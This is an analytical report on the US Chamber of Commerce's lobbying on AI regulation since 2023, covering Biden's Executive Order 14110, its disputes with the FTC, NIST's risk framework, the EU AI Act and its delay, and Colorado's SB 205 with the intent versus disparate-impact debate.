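# The US Chamber of Commerce's lobbying on AI policy since 2023

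## The Chamber, Biden's 2023 executive order and the Federal Trade Commission

The US Chamber of Commerce (the Chamber) is a private association and the largest business lobby in the United States. It is separate from the federal Department of Commerce and from state and local chambers of commerce. In its *AI Exports Program Comments* (2025), the Chamber says it represents companies of all sizes in every sector, as well as local chambers. Most of its AI filings come from its technology policy arm, the Chamber Technology Engagement Center (C_TEC). Tom Quaadman spoke for C_TEC in 2023. The Chamber's *Chamber Technology Engagement Center* page now lists Jordan Crenshaw as senior vice president and Michael Richards as policy director.

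In 2022 the Chamber set up a Commission on AI Competitiveness, Inclusion, and Innovation, chaired by two former members of Congress, the Democrat John Delaney and the Republican Mike Ferguson. Its other members came from companies such as IBM and Salesforce, from think tanks and from universities. In its March 2023 findings, published as *Artificial Intelligence Commission 2023* (2023), the commission warned that "a failure to regulate AI will harm the economy". It wanted risk-based regulation, with stricter rules for uses of AI that could do more harm, and it wanted lawmakers to check what existing law already covers and legislate only for the gaps. Insurance Journal's *U.S. Chamber of Commerce Calls for AI Regulation* (2023) described this as a departure from the lobby's usual stance.

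The AI Commission also complained that states and cities were creating an "uneven patchwork of law". The Chamber wants to solve this through federal preemption, in which federal law displaces state law on the same subject.

*Generative Influence* (Tanglis and O'Grady, 2026) counted 91 Chamber lobbyists who worked on AI issues in 2025, more than for any other organisation. Microsoft had 63 and Meta had 55. Tanglis and O'Grady wrote for Public Citizen, a consumer group that wants stricter AI rules, but took their numbers from House disclosure forms. The count includes work on data centers and autonomous vehicles, and the same lobbyists also work on other subjects. Public Citizen's earlier *AI Lobbyists Descend on Washington DC* (2024) counted 81 Chamber lobbyists for 2023, also the highest figure, but left out data centers, so part of the rise may come from the change of method. Spending on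 AI alone is not public. Legis1, a site that tracks lobbying, put the Chamber's total across all issues at $19.34 million for the first quarter of 2025.

### What Executive Order 14110 required

President Joe Biden signed his main order on AI, *Executive Order 14110* (2023), on 30 October 2023. It gave federal agencies roughly 150 tasks, many with deadlines counted from the signing date.

The order's reporting requirement affected AI companies most directly. Biden used the Defense Production Act, a Korean War law that gives presidents power over industry for national defense, to have the Commerce Department require reports from any company developing a "dual-use foundation model". The term meant a broadly capable model, with at least tens of billions of parameters, that could pose a serious security risk, for instance by making it much easier for a non-expert to build a biological weapon.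 Until the department wrote its own technical definition, the requirement applied to models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, or 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequences. Companies had to disclose their training plans, how they protected the model's weights (the numbers that determine its outputs) and the results of red-team tests, in which testers attack a system to find its flaws. Owners of very large computing clusters had to report the clusters' location and computing power. The order did not require companies to get a license, so a company that reported bad test results could still release its model.

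Biden's order also gave the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the standards agency inside the Commerce Department, 270 days to write guidelines for red-team tests and a generative AI companion to its AI Risk Management Framework. NIST had published the framework, a guide to finding and reducing the risks of an AI system, in January 2023, and businesses had welcomed it because it was voluntary. The order directed the Department of Homeland Security to build the framework into its safety guidelines for critical infrastructure. Agencies were then to take steps to make those guidelines, or suitable parts of them, mandatory, which could make the framework compulsory for some businesses.

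The order left federal agencies' own use of AI to the Office of Management and Budget, the White House budget office, which drafted separate rules. Most of the order did not apply to independent regulators, because its definition of "agency" excluded them. These regulators included the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces the federal ban on unfair or deceptive business practices, and the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), which polices lenders. Biden could only encourage them to use their existing powers.

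### The statement of 30 October 2023

Quaadman responded to the order the same day, in a statement the Chamber posted as *AI EO Timeline* (2023). He wanted the United States to lead in building a risk-based framework backed by industry standards. He called the order a step towards that goal but said more work remained.

He praised Biden's plans to attract highly skilled workers, pay for better coordination within government and develop standards faster. The AI Commission had asked for much the same seven months earlier, including changes to the H-1B visa for skilled workers and closer cooperation between agencies. In its running notes on AI policy from late 2023, the Chamber described staff attending the signing ceremony and called it "encouraging" that the order included several of the AI Commission's priorities.

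Quaadman's first complaint was that the order's short, overlapping deadlines would leave too little time for outside comment. He argued that this would lead to ill-informed rules and worse cooperation between agencies. The deadlines were indeed short and overlapping, at 90, 150, 180, 240 and 270 days. But the Chamber's own AI Commission had earlier urged speed, citing a "short window of opportunity" and concluding that "the time to address these issues is now".

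Quaadman's second complaint was about the FTC and the CFPB, regulators Biden could not command. He said they should not treat the order as "a license to do as they please". In his view, they had to stay within the mandates Congress gave them and respect the major questions doctrine. Under this doctrine, a court will not let an agency decide a matter of great economic and political significance unless Congress has clearly authorized it to. The Supreme Court set out the doctrine in *West Virginia v. EPA* in 2022, when it held that the Environmental Protection Agency could not use a general clause of the Clean Air Act to move the country's electricity generation away from coal.

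The argument also applies fairly easily to the FTC. Section 5 of the FTC Act bans "unfair or deceptive" practices but does not mention algorithms, so an FTC rule for AI across the whole economy would have to rest on a broad, old phrase, much as the EPA's plan did. A suit against one company for lying about its AI product would be on firmer ground because the statute explicitly bans deception. The doctrine is therefore a much greater threat to sweeping rules than to ordinary enforcement. An executive order cannot add to the powers Congress gave an agency, so Quaadman's warning restated existing law. It is best read as notice that the Chamber was ready to fight over the limits of those powers.

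Quaadman said nothing about the duty to report safety tests, for or against.

### The filings: less than outright opposition

On 3 November the Office of Management and Budget (2023) invited comments until 5 December on its draft rules for agencies' use of AI. The draft would require agencies to follow minimum practices for managing risk wherever AI affected people's rights or safety. On 14 November the Chamber and other associations asked for an extension, which the budget office refused. In its December 2023 comments the Chamber said that it could offer only limited feedback as a result. It also wrote to the House Oversight Committee, asking Congress to make sure that businesses got enough time.

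The comments the Chamber was able to make closely followed the AI Commission's positions. The budget office's draft called for each agency to publish a yearly list of all the ways it used AI; the Chamber wanted the list to cover only high-risk uses. It thought the category of "rights-impacting" AI was so broad that it would include harmless tools, and it asked the office to align the draft with NIST's framework. It also pointed out that no technical or professional standards existed for auditing algorithms, so auditors might check for the wrong things. That objection was fair in 2023, though it is as much a reason to write standards quickly as to delay audits.

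Somewhat at odds with Quaadman's statement, the Chamber complained that the draft set no timelines for agencies' impact assessments, testing and independent evaluations. It feared that purchases would stall while officials waited for one step to finish before starting the next. Companies that sell AI to the government have an obvious interest in avoiding such delays. The final memorandum, which the budget office issued in March 2024, kept both the yearly inventory and the rights-impacting category.

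In September 2024, the Commerce Department proposed a permanent rule for the reporting duty, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models* (2024). According to the law firm Akin Gump's *BIS Proposes Reporting Requirements for Large AI Models and Computing Clusters*, developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations and owners of the largest computing clusters would notify the bureau every quarter of their plans for the next six months, then answer its follow-up questions.

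In its October 2024 filing, the Chamber asked the bureau to require annual reports instead of quarterly ones and to give clearer instructions, for example on whether a company must report the same cluster again each quarter. It also asked the bureau to keep the reports confidential and exempt from public records requests, because they would hold sensitive information. The Chamber did not dispute the government's authority to demand the reports or ask the bureau to withdraw the rule, so the filing does not support some accounts' claim that the Chamber opposed mandatory safety reporting.

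The Chamber's evidence was thin. The bureau had estimated a total burden of 5,000 hours a year, spread over no more than fifteen companies. The Chamber divided 5,000 by fifteen and took the result, 333 hours, as the most that any company would need. That is backwards, because if fewer companies shared the same total, each would need more hours. The Chamber also said that a survey of its members showed the estimate was too low, because a report would require work from engineers, evaluators, sales forecasters and lawyers, but it gave no figure of its own. Its description of the work is plausible, but it doesn't show how much annual reporting would save, or what the government would miss when a new model can appear between reports.

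Others took a harder line than the Chamber. The Americans for Prosperity Foundation (2024), a free-market group, called for the bureau to withdraw the rule and called the use of the Defense Production Act an abuse. At a U.S. House hearing, a member from South Carolina called the reporting regime "quite frankly, illegal" and cited a letter from 20 state attorneys general. The Chamber's position was much closer to that of the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA, 2024), which supported the bureau's aims and asked for reports once or twice a year.

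The Chamber later took a harder tone on legal authority. Its *2026 Chamber Technology Priorities* (2026) asked agencies not to misapply "national security laws" to unrelated domestic policy. The Defense Production Act fits that description, although the Chamber did not name it. The rule was already dead by then, as the Commerce Department had not finished it when Biden left office.

### The dispute with Lina Khan's FTC

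Quaadman's warning to the FTC came two years into an open fight between the Chamber and the agency. Lina Khan, a critic of corporate concentration, became the FTC's chair in June 2021. That November the Chamber (2021) sent the agency three letters, filed more than 30 requests for its records and threatened to sue. One letter objected to "zombie votes", which a commissioner had cast before he left and the agency counted afterwards. Another accused the agency of taking direction from the White House. The third attacked its notices warning 1,800 companies of heavy penalties. None of the letters was about AI. Suzanne Clark, the Chamber's president, said that the FTC had gone to war against business and that business had to "go to war back" (PYMNTS, *US Chamber of Commerce Says FTC Is Overstepping Authority*). The FTC replied that the Chamber was declaring war on it just after it had announced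 a push against corporate crime. *Corporate America unloads on Biden's newly active business watchdogs* (Reuters, 2021) described the letters as part of a wider business campaign against Biden's antitrust enforcers.

In February 2023, Neil Bradley, the Chamber's policy chief, wrote to the congressional committees that oversee the FTC. He asked them to hold hearings and to give the agency no new power to make or enforce rules until they had investigated it and put guardrails in place. He cited the resignation of Christine Wilson, a commissioner who had accused Khan of mismanagement, an inspector general's criticism of the agency's use of unpaid consultants, and a staff survey in which 28.8 percent of respondents disagreed that the leadership kept high standards of honesty. The strongest evidence is the inspector general's criticism, which came from inside the government. Bradley himself treated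 Wilson's allegations as unconfirmed, and he claimed that morale had plummeted but gave no earlier survey result to compare with the 28.8 percent.

His legal case was more substantial, though AI was only a small part of it. The FTC was considering rules on data privacy and on the fees companies charge. Bradley argued that because Congress had passed no privacy law, the agency had no authority under *West Virginia v. EPA* to write its own. He added that the phrase "commercial surveillance" appeared both in the FTC's privacy proceeding and in the White House's AI Bill of Rights, a 2022 statement of principles, and he took the overlap as a sign that the agency had lost its independence. The shared phrase is weak evidence of that, but the letter shows why the Chamber reacted as it did to the White House's AI order in October. It already believed that Khan was writing economy-wide rules on the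 White House's behalf.

The letter's timing was still awkward for the Chamber. Three weeks later, its AI Commission called for regulating AI, starting with "appropriate enforcement of existing laws." For consumer products, that enforcement falls largely to the FTC, the agency the Chamber had just asked Congress to restrain.

Khan answered doubts about her authority over AI by saying that she needed no new law. In September 2024 the FTC announced Operation AI Comply, a group of cases against companies that it accused of using AI to deceive people or of making false promises about it. Khan said the cases made clear that "there is no AI exemption from the laws on the books". In general terms, this is very similar to the AI Commission's own view. The disagreement was over how far existing laws extend.

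The FTC brought a case against Rytr, which sold a writing tool with a feature that drafted product reviews for users to edit and post. *FTC Reverses Rytr Consent Order Amid Push for Federal AI Standards*, by the law firm Alston & Bird, recounts that the FTC accused Rytr of giving its customers the "means and instrumentalities" to deceive others, not of posting fake reviews itself. Rytr settled without admitting liability and agreed to stop offering any AI service dedicated to reviews or testimonials. Andrew Ferguson, a Republican FTC commissioner, dissented. The Software & Information Industry Association (SIIA) objected that the tool had both lawful and unlawful uses and that the order would discourage companies from making general-purpose products.

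On 22 December 2025 the FTC, now chaired by Ferguson, set the order aside. It concluded that the original complaint had not met the legal tests and that the order placed an undue burden on AI innovation. The Trump administration had told the agency to look for such burdens in its past cases. The FTC also reasoned, in an argument similar to SIIA's, that possible misuse could not justify banning a whole category of service without evidence of fraud or real harm to consumers. It added that it would keep pursuing companies that use AI to deceive.

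The Chamber appears to have made no public comment on Rytr or on Khan's other notable AI project, an inquiry that the FTC opened in January 2024 into investments and partnerships between cloud providers and AI developers. The FTC sent compulsory orders to Alphabet, Amazon, Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI. The inquiry ended in a staff report in January 2025, and Ferguson dissented from the section in which the staff speculated about the partnerships' future effects. The Chamber's silence on both is a little surprising, because it had promised to use every tool it had against Khan. It may have stayed silent because it objected to rules that bind whole industries, while Rytr was a single small company and the inquiry produced no rule.

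The Chamber's hostility toward the FTC did not outlast Khan's tenure. By 2025 it was citing the FTC's powers as a reason why states need no AI laws of their own. In its 2026 priorities, it named the FTC and state attorneys general as the proper enforcers of a national privacy law, mainly because it feared the alternative, private lawsuits.

### After the order: the 2025 request on NIST's framework

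Donald Trump revoked Executive Order 14110 on his first day back in office, 20 January 2025, and three days later signed an order on removing barriers to American leadership in AI. The Chamber cited the new order in its March 2025 comments on the administration's AI plans. Guidance, reports and company promises from the Biden administration remained in place or had an uncertain status after the revocation, and in October 2025 the Chamber asked the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy to remove them.

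Richards (2025) made the request in a long reply to the office's call for ideas on regulatory reform, which listed five policies and documents left over from the Biden administration. The first was the set of voluntary commitments that AI companies had made to the Biden White House in 2023, which included testing their models before release. Richards wanted the administration to dissolve them formally to remove any doubt about whether they were enforceable. He also asked for changes to, or a decision on, three other documents: Justice Department guidance that told prosecutors to consider how a company manages AI risk, Labor Department principles on AI and workers, and a Commerce Department report on models whose weights anyone can download.

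For the remaining item, NIST's AI Risk Management Framework, Richards asked for a revision to match Trump's AI Action Plan of July 2025, under which NIST was to remove the framework's references to misinformation, diversity and climate change. He also argued that state legislators increasingly cited the framework as a "de facto regulatory baseline", which might entrench conflicting standards.

Two years earlier the Chamber had strongly supported the same document. In a June 2023 letter to two senators, Quaadman recalled that the Chamber had called for such a framework as early as 2020, had answered all four of NIST's requests for comment and had spoken at the launch. He quoted the AI Commission, which wanted standards "like NIST's AI RMF" to supplement formal rules for lower-risk uses of AI. The commission had invited NIST to open the event where it released its report. The R Street Institute,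 in *U.S. Chamber AI Commission Report Offers Constructive Path Forward*, found that the report and the framework complemented each other well; one of the institute's fellows, Adam Thierer, had sat on the commission. In December 2023 the Chamber was still urging the budget office to follow the framework more closely.

The Chamber's positions can be read as consistent, because it had praised a voluntary guide, and a guide stops being voluntary once a statute, such as Colorado's 2024 AI law, directs companies to measure themselves against it. Richards asked for a revision, not a repeal, and elsewhere in the same letter he wanted the Defense Department to use NIST's security standards for AI. The worry about conflicting standards is harder to follow. Two states that refer to the same federal framework will differ less than two states that each write their own, and Richards gave no example of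 a conflict that the framework had caused.

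## The Chamber's campaign on the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act, unlike NIST's framework, is binding law. The European Commission, the EU's executive arm, proposed it in 2021. The European Parliament and the member states' governments agreed on a text in December 2023, and the Act came into force in August 2024. The Chamber had lobbied on it since the first draft, in both Washington and Brussels.

### What the Act requires

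The Act sorts AI systems into four tiers of risk. It bans the top tier, which now covers nine practices, including social scoring and emotion recognition at work, according to the European Commission's *AI Act*. The high-risk tier includes software that sorts CVs, scores exams or helps decide who gets a loan, as well as safety components in products such as surgical robots. Companies that build high-risk systems must manage the risks, check the quality of their data, keep records, allow for human oversight and show that the systems comply before selling them. Systems in the third tier, such as chatbots, mainly have to disclose that they are AI. The Act adds no duties for the rest.

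The Act has a separate chapter on general-purpose models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Gemini. Their developers must document each model, publish a summary of its training data and adopt a copyright policy. The Act presumes that a model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10^25 computing operations, a tenth of the threshold in Biden's order. The developer must also test such a model for serious dangers, reduce them, protect the model from theft and report serious incidents. The Commission can add models below the threshold, and a developer can argue that a model above it should not be classed as a systemic risk.

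The maximum fine for a banned practice is €35 million or 7 percent of a company's worldwide annual sales, whichever is higher. For developers of general-purpose models, it is €15 million or 3 percent. Under the original timetable, these rules were to take effect in stages between February 2025 and August 2027.

### The objections of 2023

The Chamber (2021) responded to the first draft of the Act with ten principles, including risk-based rules, attention to existing law and respect for international standards. On 21 March 2023, twelve days after its AI Commission had called for risk-based regulation in the United States, the Chamber (2023) sent detailed objections to the co-chairs of the US-EU Trade and Technology Council, a forum for coordinating policy. The co-chairs were three members of Biden's cabinet and two European commissioners. The Chamber feared that the Europeans were drifting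 away from a "risk-based and use case specific approach" and asked them to keep to one, but it did not reject the Act.

The Chamber first objected to bans on whole classes of AI, especially the European Parliament's plan to stop private companies from using biometric identification. The final Act's ban on real-time biometric identification covers only law enforcement in public places. The Act still bans eight practices, up from four in the 2021 proposal. The additions include emotion recognition in workplaces and schools.

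The Chamber also opposed putting all general-purpose AI under the high-risk rules, since much of it is harmless. It wanted to return to the 2021 draft, which regulated particular uses. The negotiators took neither approach and wrote the separate chapter instead.

Its third request was that the Act not ban exports or reach beyond the EU's borders. The final text has no export ban, but it applies to foreign companies that sell AI in the EU and to some whose systems produce results used there.

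The Chamber's last objection was to giving regulators access to source code, private data sets and other proprietary information. It warned of hacking and industrial espionage and wanted regulators to test "the outcomes of AI systems, as opposed to their inputs". A regulator can, for example, run a hiring tool on sample applications and see whether it rejects more women, but such tests may miss rare failures and often do not reveal the cause of a problem. The final Act lets regulators see a high-risk system's source code only if they need it to check compliance and other tests have not settled the question. This is close to the Chamber's fallback position of limiting access to "exceptional, high-risk use cases".

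The Chamber therefore got part of what it wanted on all four points, though it is hard to say how much its lobbying contributed. France, Germany and Italy, which had votes on the Act, also fought strict rules for general-purpose models.

Torres and Helzer (2023), two of the Chamber's international policy staff, repeated most of these points on 30 June, two weeks after the Parliament adopted its amendments. They added a warning about labeling "entire sectors as high-risk", but quoted none of the amendments. They still objected to high-risk rules for all general-purpose AI, although the amendments already set separate rules for the underlying models.

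In September, Chorlins (2023), the Chamber's senior vice president for Europe, published comments on the Act for the Biden administration. After the political agreement in December, the Chamber (2023) wrote that the Act failed to balance risk and innovation. It also wrote that the Act "may open the door to discriminate against U.S. firms", but did not name a provision that would do so.

AmCham EU, a separate association that represents American companies in Europe, was more positive. Its *Balancing the AI Act* (2023) called the agreement "a critical milestone" and then discussed what the technical meetings should still fix.

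### Implementation and the appeal to Trump

In September 2024 the Chamber responded to two European consultations. Chorlins (2024) submitted the Chamber's response on general-purpose AI, for which a Code of Practice was planned. *Regulating General Purpose AI in the EU* (Torchio and Goodgeri, 2025) describes the code as a tool to help developers comply while standards bodies write the technical standards. In its *AI in the Financial Sector EU Consultation Response*, the Chamber warned against new AI guidance that would duplicate the many rules financial firms already follow.

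After Trump returned to office, the Chamber asked his administration for more forceful help. On 12 March 2025, it and 13 other associations, including CCIA and the National Association of Manufacturers, sent the *Multi association letter to President Trump on international AI priorities* (2025). They urged Trump to use "available diplomatic and economic tools" to deter foreign governments from adopting harmful AI rules, and named the EU and Brazil. They also asked for AI to be included in the aims of future trade agreements and for source code and model weights to be protected. The signatories did not mention tariffs, but the administration had already threatened tariffs over the EU's digital rules, as Stieffatre pointed out in *Digital and tech industry urges Donald Trump to oppose European AI regulations*.

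Sean Heather, the Chamber's head of international regulatory affairs, presented its case to a House subcommittee on 21 May. His testimony, *AI Regulation and the Future of US Leadership* (Heather, 2025), focused on the draft Code of Practice. He said the code would make developers disclose their models' architecture, size and limitations to the EU's AI Office, to companies that build on the models and perhaps to the public. He doubted that the office could keep such information safe. He also objected that the draft went beyond the Act on outside testing, departed from a code the G7 countries had agreed, and could become a "de facto benchmark" despite being voluntary.

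The last of these predictions has largely come true. The Commission has not asked for standards on general-purpose models and points developers to the code instead, according to *AI Act* (2025), a guide by the European Parliament's research service. But unlike a formal standard, the code does not give companies that follow it a legal presumption of compliance. American companies split over the final version. Meta refused to sign. Google signed, and said in *We will sign the EU AI Code of Practice* that the text had improved, though it still feared that the Act and the code would slow AI in Europe.

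Other parts of the testimony were out of date. Heather repeated, almost word for word, the 2023 complaint about applying high-risk rules to all general-purpose AI, which the Act as passed does not do.

Heather asked Washington to review European policies, discourage allies from copying them and push back against discrimination. The Chamber's *Response to OSTP's Request for Information on Regulatory Reform for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), an October letter from Richards to the White House science office, was more specific. It asked the office to study foreign AI rules with the US Trade Representative, especially "discriminatory thresholds" such as computing power or model size, and then to consider trade negotiations and enforcement. In its December comments on AI exports, the Chamber also supported a federal analysis of foreign rules that hold back American sales.

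### Stopping the clock

On 6 June 2025 Poland proposed that EU ministers "stop the clock" on the Act. Helzer and Torres (2025) backed the idea the same day. They argued that the Act was not ready because the AI Office was not fully operational, national regulators were behind, and the Code of Practice was late.

They were right about the preparations. According to the European Parliament's guide, the European standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025 for the standards on high-risk systems. By October 2026 they had published one standard. Without the standards, a company knows, for example, that it must control the quality of its data, but not what regulators will accept.

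Helzer and Torres's economic evidence was weaker. They cited costs of €300,000 to €400,000 for a small firm that develops high-risk AI, plus €29,277 a year for each system, and attributed both figures to the EU's impact assessment. The figures do not cover general-purpose models, whose American developers, according to the same article, carry the heaviest burden. Helzer and Torres also compared the 13.5 percent of EU enterprises that used AI in 2024 with the 98 percent of US small businesses that used at least one "AI-enabled tool". The two surveys measured different things, and the Act's requirements could not have caused the gap because none applied before February 2025.

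A Commission spokesman ruled out any pause in July 2025, although executives at European companies such as Airbus, ASML and Mistral had asked for one. In November the Commission changed course and proposed the Digital Omnibus on AI, a law to amend the Act. Digital Policy Alert dates the provisional deal to 7 May 2026, the Parliament's vote to 16 June and the governments' approval to 29 June. The changes took effect on 27 July, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*. They included easier requirements for some categories of business and a ban on AI that makes sexual images of people without their consent or child sexual abuse material.

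| Rules | Original date | Date now in force |
|---|---|---|
| First eight bans | 2 February 2025 | Unchanged |
| Duties on general-purpose models | 2 August 2025 | Unchanged |
| Fines for developers of general-purpose models | 2 August 2026 | Unchanged |
| Ban on AI for non-consensual sexual images and child abuse material | None | 2 December 2026 |
| High-risk uses, such as hiring and credit | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
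| High-risk AI in regulated products | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |

The delay did little for the developers the Chamber had worried about most, because the rules on general-purpose models still became enforceable on schedule (Euronews, *EU rules on AI models become enforceable. What's going to change?*, 2026). It mainly helped companies that make or use high-risk systems, many of them European. The Chamber's support probably made little difference, given the missing standards and the pressure from European industry.

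Consumer advocates opposed the delay. Peter Norwood of Finance Watch told Euronews (2025) that under the proposals a biased model could deny someone a loan without their knowledge. Raposo, a legal scholar who thinks the Act overregulates, called the changes "more cosmetic than real" in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* (2026). The European Parliament largely agreed, saying in *AI Act* (2026) that the changes kept the law's main provisions and its risk-based approach.

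### Does the Act discriminate against American companies?

The Chamber's case is mostly about who has to follow the rules. Heather cited Stanford's count of leading models in 2024, which lists 40 from the United States, 15 from China and three from Europe. Any threshold for the largest models will therefore mainly affect American companies.

But the threshold is measured in computing operations, and a French developer whose model crosses it has the same duties as a Californian one. The law firm Cooley notes that the Act applies to anyone who places AI on the EU market, wherever they are based. The Chamber also raised no such complaint about the Commerce Department's proposed reporting rule, which used a computing threshold too. Heather did find one rule that treats foreign companies differently, which requires some of them to appoint a representative in the EU. The burden is modest, and the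 rule gives regulators someone to contact.

The Chamber's *Arbitrary & Abusive* (2025) reports that, over a decade, American companies paid €12.42 billion of the €12.98 billion that the EU imposed in fines for abuse of a dominant position, and received 16 of the 20 largest privacy fines. None of these fines came under the AI Act. The totals also don't show whether American companies were fined because of bias or because of their size, since only a dominant company can abuse its dominance, and the dominant technology companies are mostly American.

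The Chamber has a stronger case when it objects to fines based on worldwide sales. *The EU's Fine Regime Is a Costly Policy Problem Washington Cannot Afford* (2026), from the think tank ITIF, makes the same objection. Suppose an American company sells €100 billion a year, a fifth of it in the EU. A 7 percent fine would cost it €7 billion, or 35 percent of its European sales, while a rival that sells only in Europe would lose 7 percent. Under the 3 percent limit for general-purpose models, the American company would still lose 15 percent. This disadvantage is real, but it comes from selling worldwide, and a European multinational would share it. The Chamber itself reports that EU officials reply that companies operating in Europe must obey its laws and that the fines do not discriminate.

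The Chamber has some evidence of discriminatory intent behind the Digital Markets Act. It quotes Andreas Schwab, who led the Parliament's work on that law, as refusing to include a European company "just to please" Biden. It quotes nothing similar about the AI Act, so its case against that law relies on unequal results. That case would fail the test the Chamber itself proposed for AI models in October 2025. In its letter that month, it argued that discrimination claims over models should require proof of intent and not "only disparate impact", meaning unequal results whether or not anyone intended them.

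The Chamber has a better case against the Cloud and AI Development Act, which the Commission proposed in June 2026. Heiber, Torres and Bradley (2026) say in *Europe's Tech Sovereignty Gamble* that it would restrict public contracts for cloud and AI services according to the provider's nationality. If they describe it correctly, this restriction is discrimination in the ordinary sense of the word, and the AI Act contains nothing like it.

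### Is the Act risk-based?

Heather told Congress that the Act was risk-based "in name only". The Chamber uses "risk-based" in a narrow sense: it wants an inventory of existing law first and new rules only for the gaps, a position it repeated in March 2025. A law could correctly rank every use of AI by danger and still fail this test if older laws already dealt with the same harms.

Heather argued that the EU had not first taken stock of its existing laws, which already covered consumer protection, product liability, medical devices, finance and cars. The European Commission replies that existing law offers some protection but is "insufficient", because it is often impossible to find out why an AI system made a decision. A rejected job applicant may then be unable to show unfair treatment, even where the law forbids it. This is a good answer for hiring and credit, but it is less convincing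 for medical devices, which already have to meet safety rules before sale. AmCham EU's *Industry calls for ambitious and simplified implementation of the AI Act* (2026) describes a joint statement in which AmCham EU and 14 other associations also complained about overlaps, but asked for a simpler Act.

The Act's chapter on general-purpose models departs furthest from the Chamber's view that risk depends on use, because it regulates models by their capabilities, whatever anyone uses them for. The case for the chapter is that one model can end up in thousands of products whose makers cannot inspect it as its developer can, and that some dangers, such as help with building a biological weapon, do not depend on any particular product. Biden's order relied on similar reasoning. Still, computing power is a crude measure of danger, because better methods let developers build equally capable models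 with less of it.

The Chamber's weakest complaint is that the Act labels "entire sectors" as high-risk. The Act lists specific uses within sectors, such as scoring exams, and exempts many systems that do only narrow procedural tasks. Most developers of the listed systems may also assess their own compliance. The 2021 draft already had such a list and also added to existing law, yet in March 2023 the Chamber asked the EU to return to that draft's approach. Two years later, Heather testified that Europe's approach had "failed from the outset".

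## Opposition to state and city AI laws

Congress has passed no broad AI law, so the Chamber's domestic fights over binding rules have mostly been with states. On 29 November 2023, the Chamber (2023) and more than 60 state and local chambers published an open letter to state leaders. They warned that a patchwork of state rules would make compliance "complex and onerous", especially for small businesses. They asked states to look for gaps in existing law before writing new rules, and wanted the federal government to lead on any comprehensive framework. In its summary of the letter, the Chamber cited California's planned rules on automated decisions as an example of the problem. Six months later, Colorado, where no chamber had signed the letter, passed the country's first broad state AI law.

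### The patchwork argument

Crenshaw and Richards (2025) set out the reasoning most clearly, arguing that companies operating nationwide are "effectively bound by the most restrictive state laws". A company that sells hiring software in every state could build a separate version for Colorado, but maintaining two versions costs more, so it may follow Colorado's rules everywhere. One state can then set the rules for the whole country, although voters elsewhere had no say.

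That account of how software companies behave is plausible, but it fits poorly with the word "patchwork". If every company follows the strictest state, it follows one set of rules, and the complaint is that those rules are too strict. Multiple sets of rules add to the burden only where they conflict or require similar work in different forms. Crenshaw and Richards do not name any two state AI laws that a company could not obey at the same time. They do cite more than 1,100 AI bills that state legislators introduced in 2025, but most bills never become law. In August 2025, the Common Sense Institute (2025), a free-market think tank in Colorado, reported that only four states had a general AI law.

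The Chamber has also opposed bills that would have made state laws more alike. In February 2025 it asked Virginia's governor, Glenn Youngkin, to veto a bill similar to Colorado's, arguing that lawmakers should rely on existing law first (Chamber, 2025). Youngkin vetoed it. Legislators from many states had formed a working group to coordinate their AI bills. They argued in *Why now is the time to act on US state AI legislation* (IAPP, 2024) that people will get the full benefit of AI only if lawmakers also deal with its risks.

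The Chamber also does not oppose all state-by-state regulation. In his October 2025 letter to the White House science office, Richards wrote that states should keep regulating insurance. The Chamber's overall record fits a preference for lighter rules at least as well as a preference for uniform ones.

### Colorado's SB 205

Colorado's Senate Bill 205 covered "high-risk" AI systems, meaning those that play a substantial part in consequential decisions, such as whether someone gets a job, a loan, a home or medical treatment.

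The law set separate duties for developers, who build AI systems, and deployers, who use them in their business. Developers had to describe a system's foreseeable uses and known harmful uses, the kinds of data they had trained it on, its limitations, and how they had tested it for discrimination. Deployers had to adopt a risk management policy, assess each system's impact every year, and tell people when AI was involved in a decision. Someone who received an unfavorable decision could ask for an explanation, correct wrong data, and appeal to a human. A deployer that discovered discrimination had 90 days to tell the state's attorney general.

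In a letter on 7 May 2024, the Chamber (2024) asked Colorado Governor Jared Polis to veto the bill. It argued that legislators had rushed the bill without analyzing the gaps in existing law, and that the bill might stop small businesses from using AI to compete with larger ones. In making these arguments, the Chamber applied its AI Commission's principles to a state bill. The letter did not mention the Chamber's later main legal objection, that the law regulated AI based on its results.

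Polis himself raised that objection. He signed the bill but complained in his signing statement that it regulated results "regardless of intent", whereas discrimination laws generally focus on intentional conduct. The following month, Richards (2024) wrote that the statement "sounded more like a veto" and urged other states to heed it.

### Intent and disparate impact

Suppose an employer's screening software passes 60 of 100 men and 30 of 100 women. Under an intent test, a rejected woman must show that the employer meant to disadvantage women. She would probably lose if the software never saw applicants' sex and marked them down for gaps in their work history, even if more women had such gaps because they had raised children.

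Under a disparate impact test, she can start by showing that women passed at half the rate of men, well below the four-fifths that federal agencies have used as a rule of thumb for spotting possible discrimination. The employer can still win by showing that the screening is necessary for the job, unless she can point to an equally good method with less unequal results.

Besides the proof of intent he asked for in October 2025, Richards wants claimants to show that the model used information about a protected trait, such as sex. He argues that unequal results can come from "benign or system-level noise" and that a test based on them would deter useful and accurate models. The worry about noise is reasonable for small samples. If the software had passed six of ten men and three of ten women, chance could easily explain the gap, but it would be an unlikely explanation for the same rates among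 200 people. Courts already use statistical tests to tell the two situations apart. An intent test would leave few cases to bring, because software has no intentions and the employer may not know why the software rejects people.

Polis and the Chamber also overstated how unusual the law was. The Supreme Court accepted disparate impact claims in employment in 1971, and Congress wrote them into the Civil Rights Act in 1991. The definition in Rodriguez's *Senate Floor Amendment* (2024) covered "unlawful differential treatment or impact", a phrase the final law kept. The word "unlawful" suggests that the law covered only effects that other laws already banned. The Reason Foundation's *Colorado’s attempt to regulate AI harms innovation, won’t protect consumers* disagrees, noting that most discrimination cases in Colorado require proof of intent and saying that the law departed substantially from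 that standard.

Even on that reading, an unequal result did not by itself break the law. Companies had to take reasonable care, and a deployer that had completed the required assessments and notices was presumed to have done so unless the attorney general showed otherwise. In November 2025 Crenshaw and Richards also complained that the law dealt with discrimination against "forms of political expression". The law's list of protected traits included age, disability and ethnicity, but not political expression.

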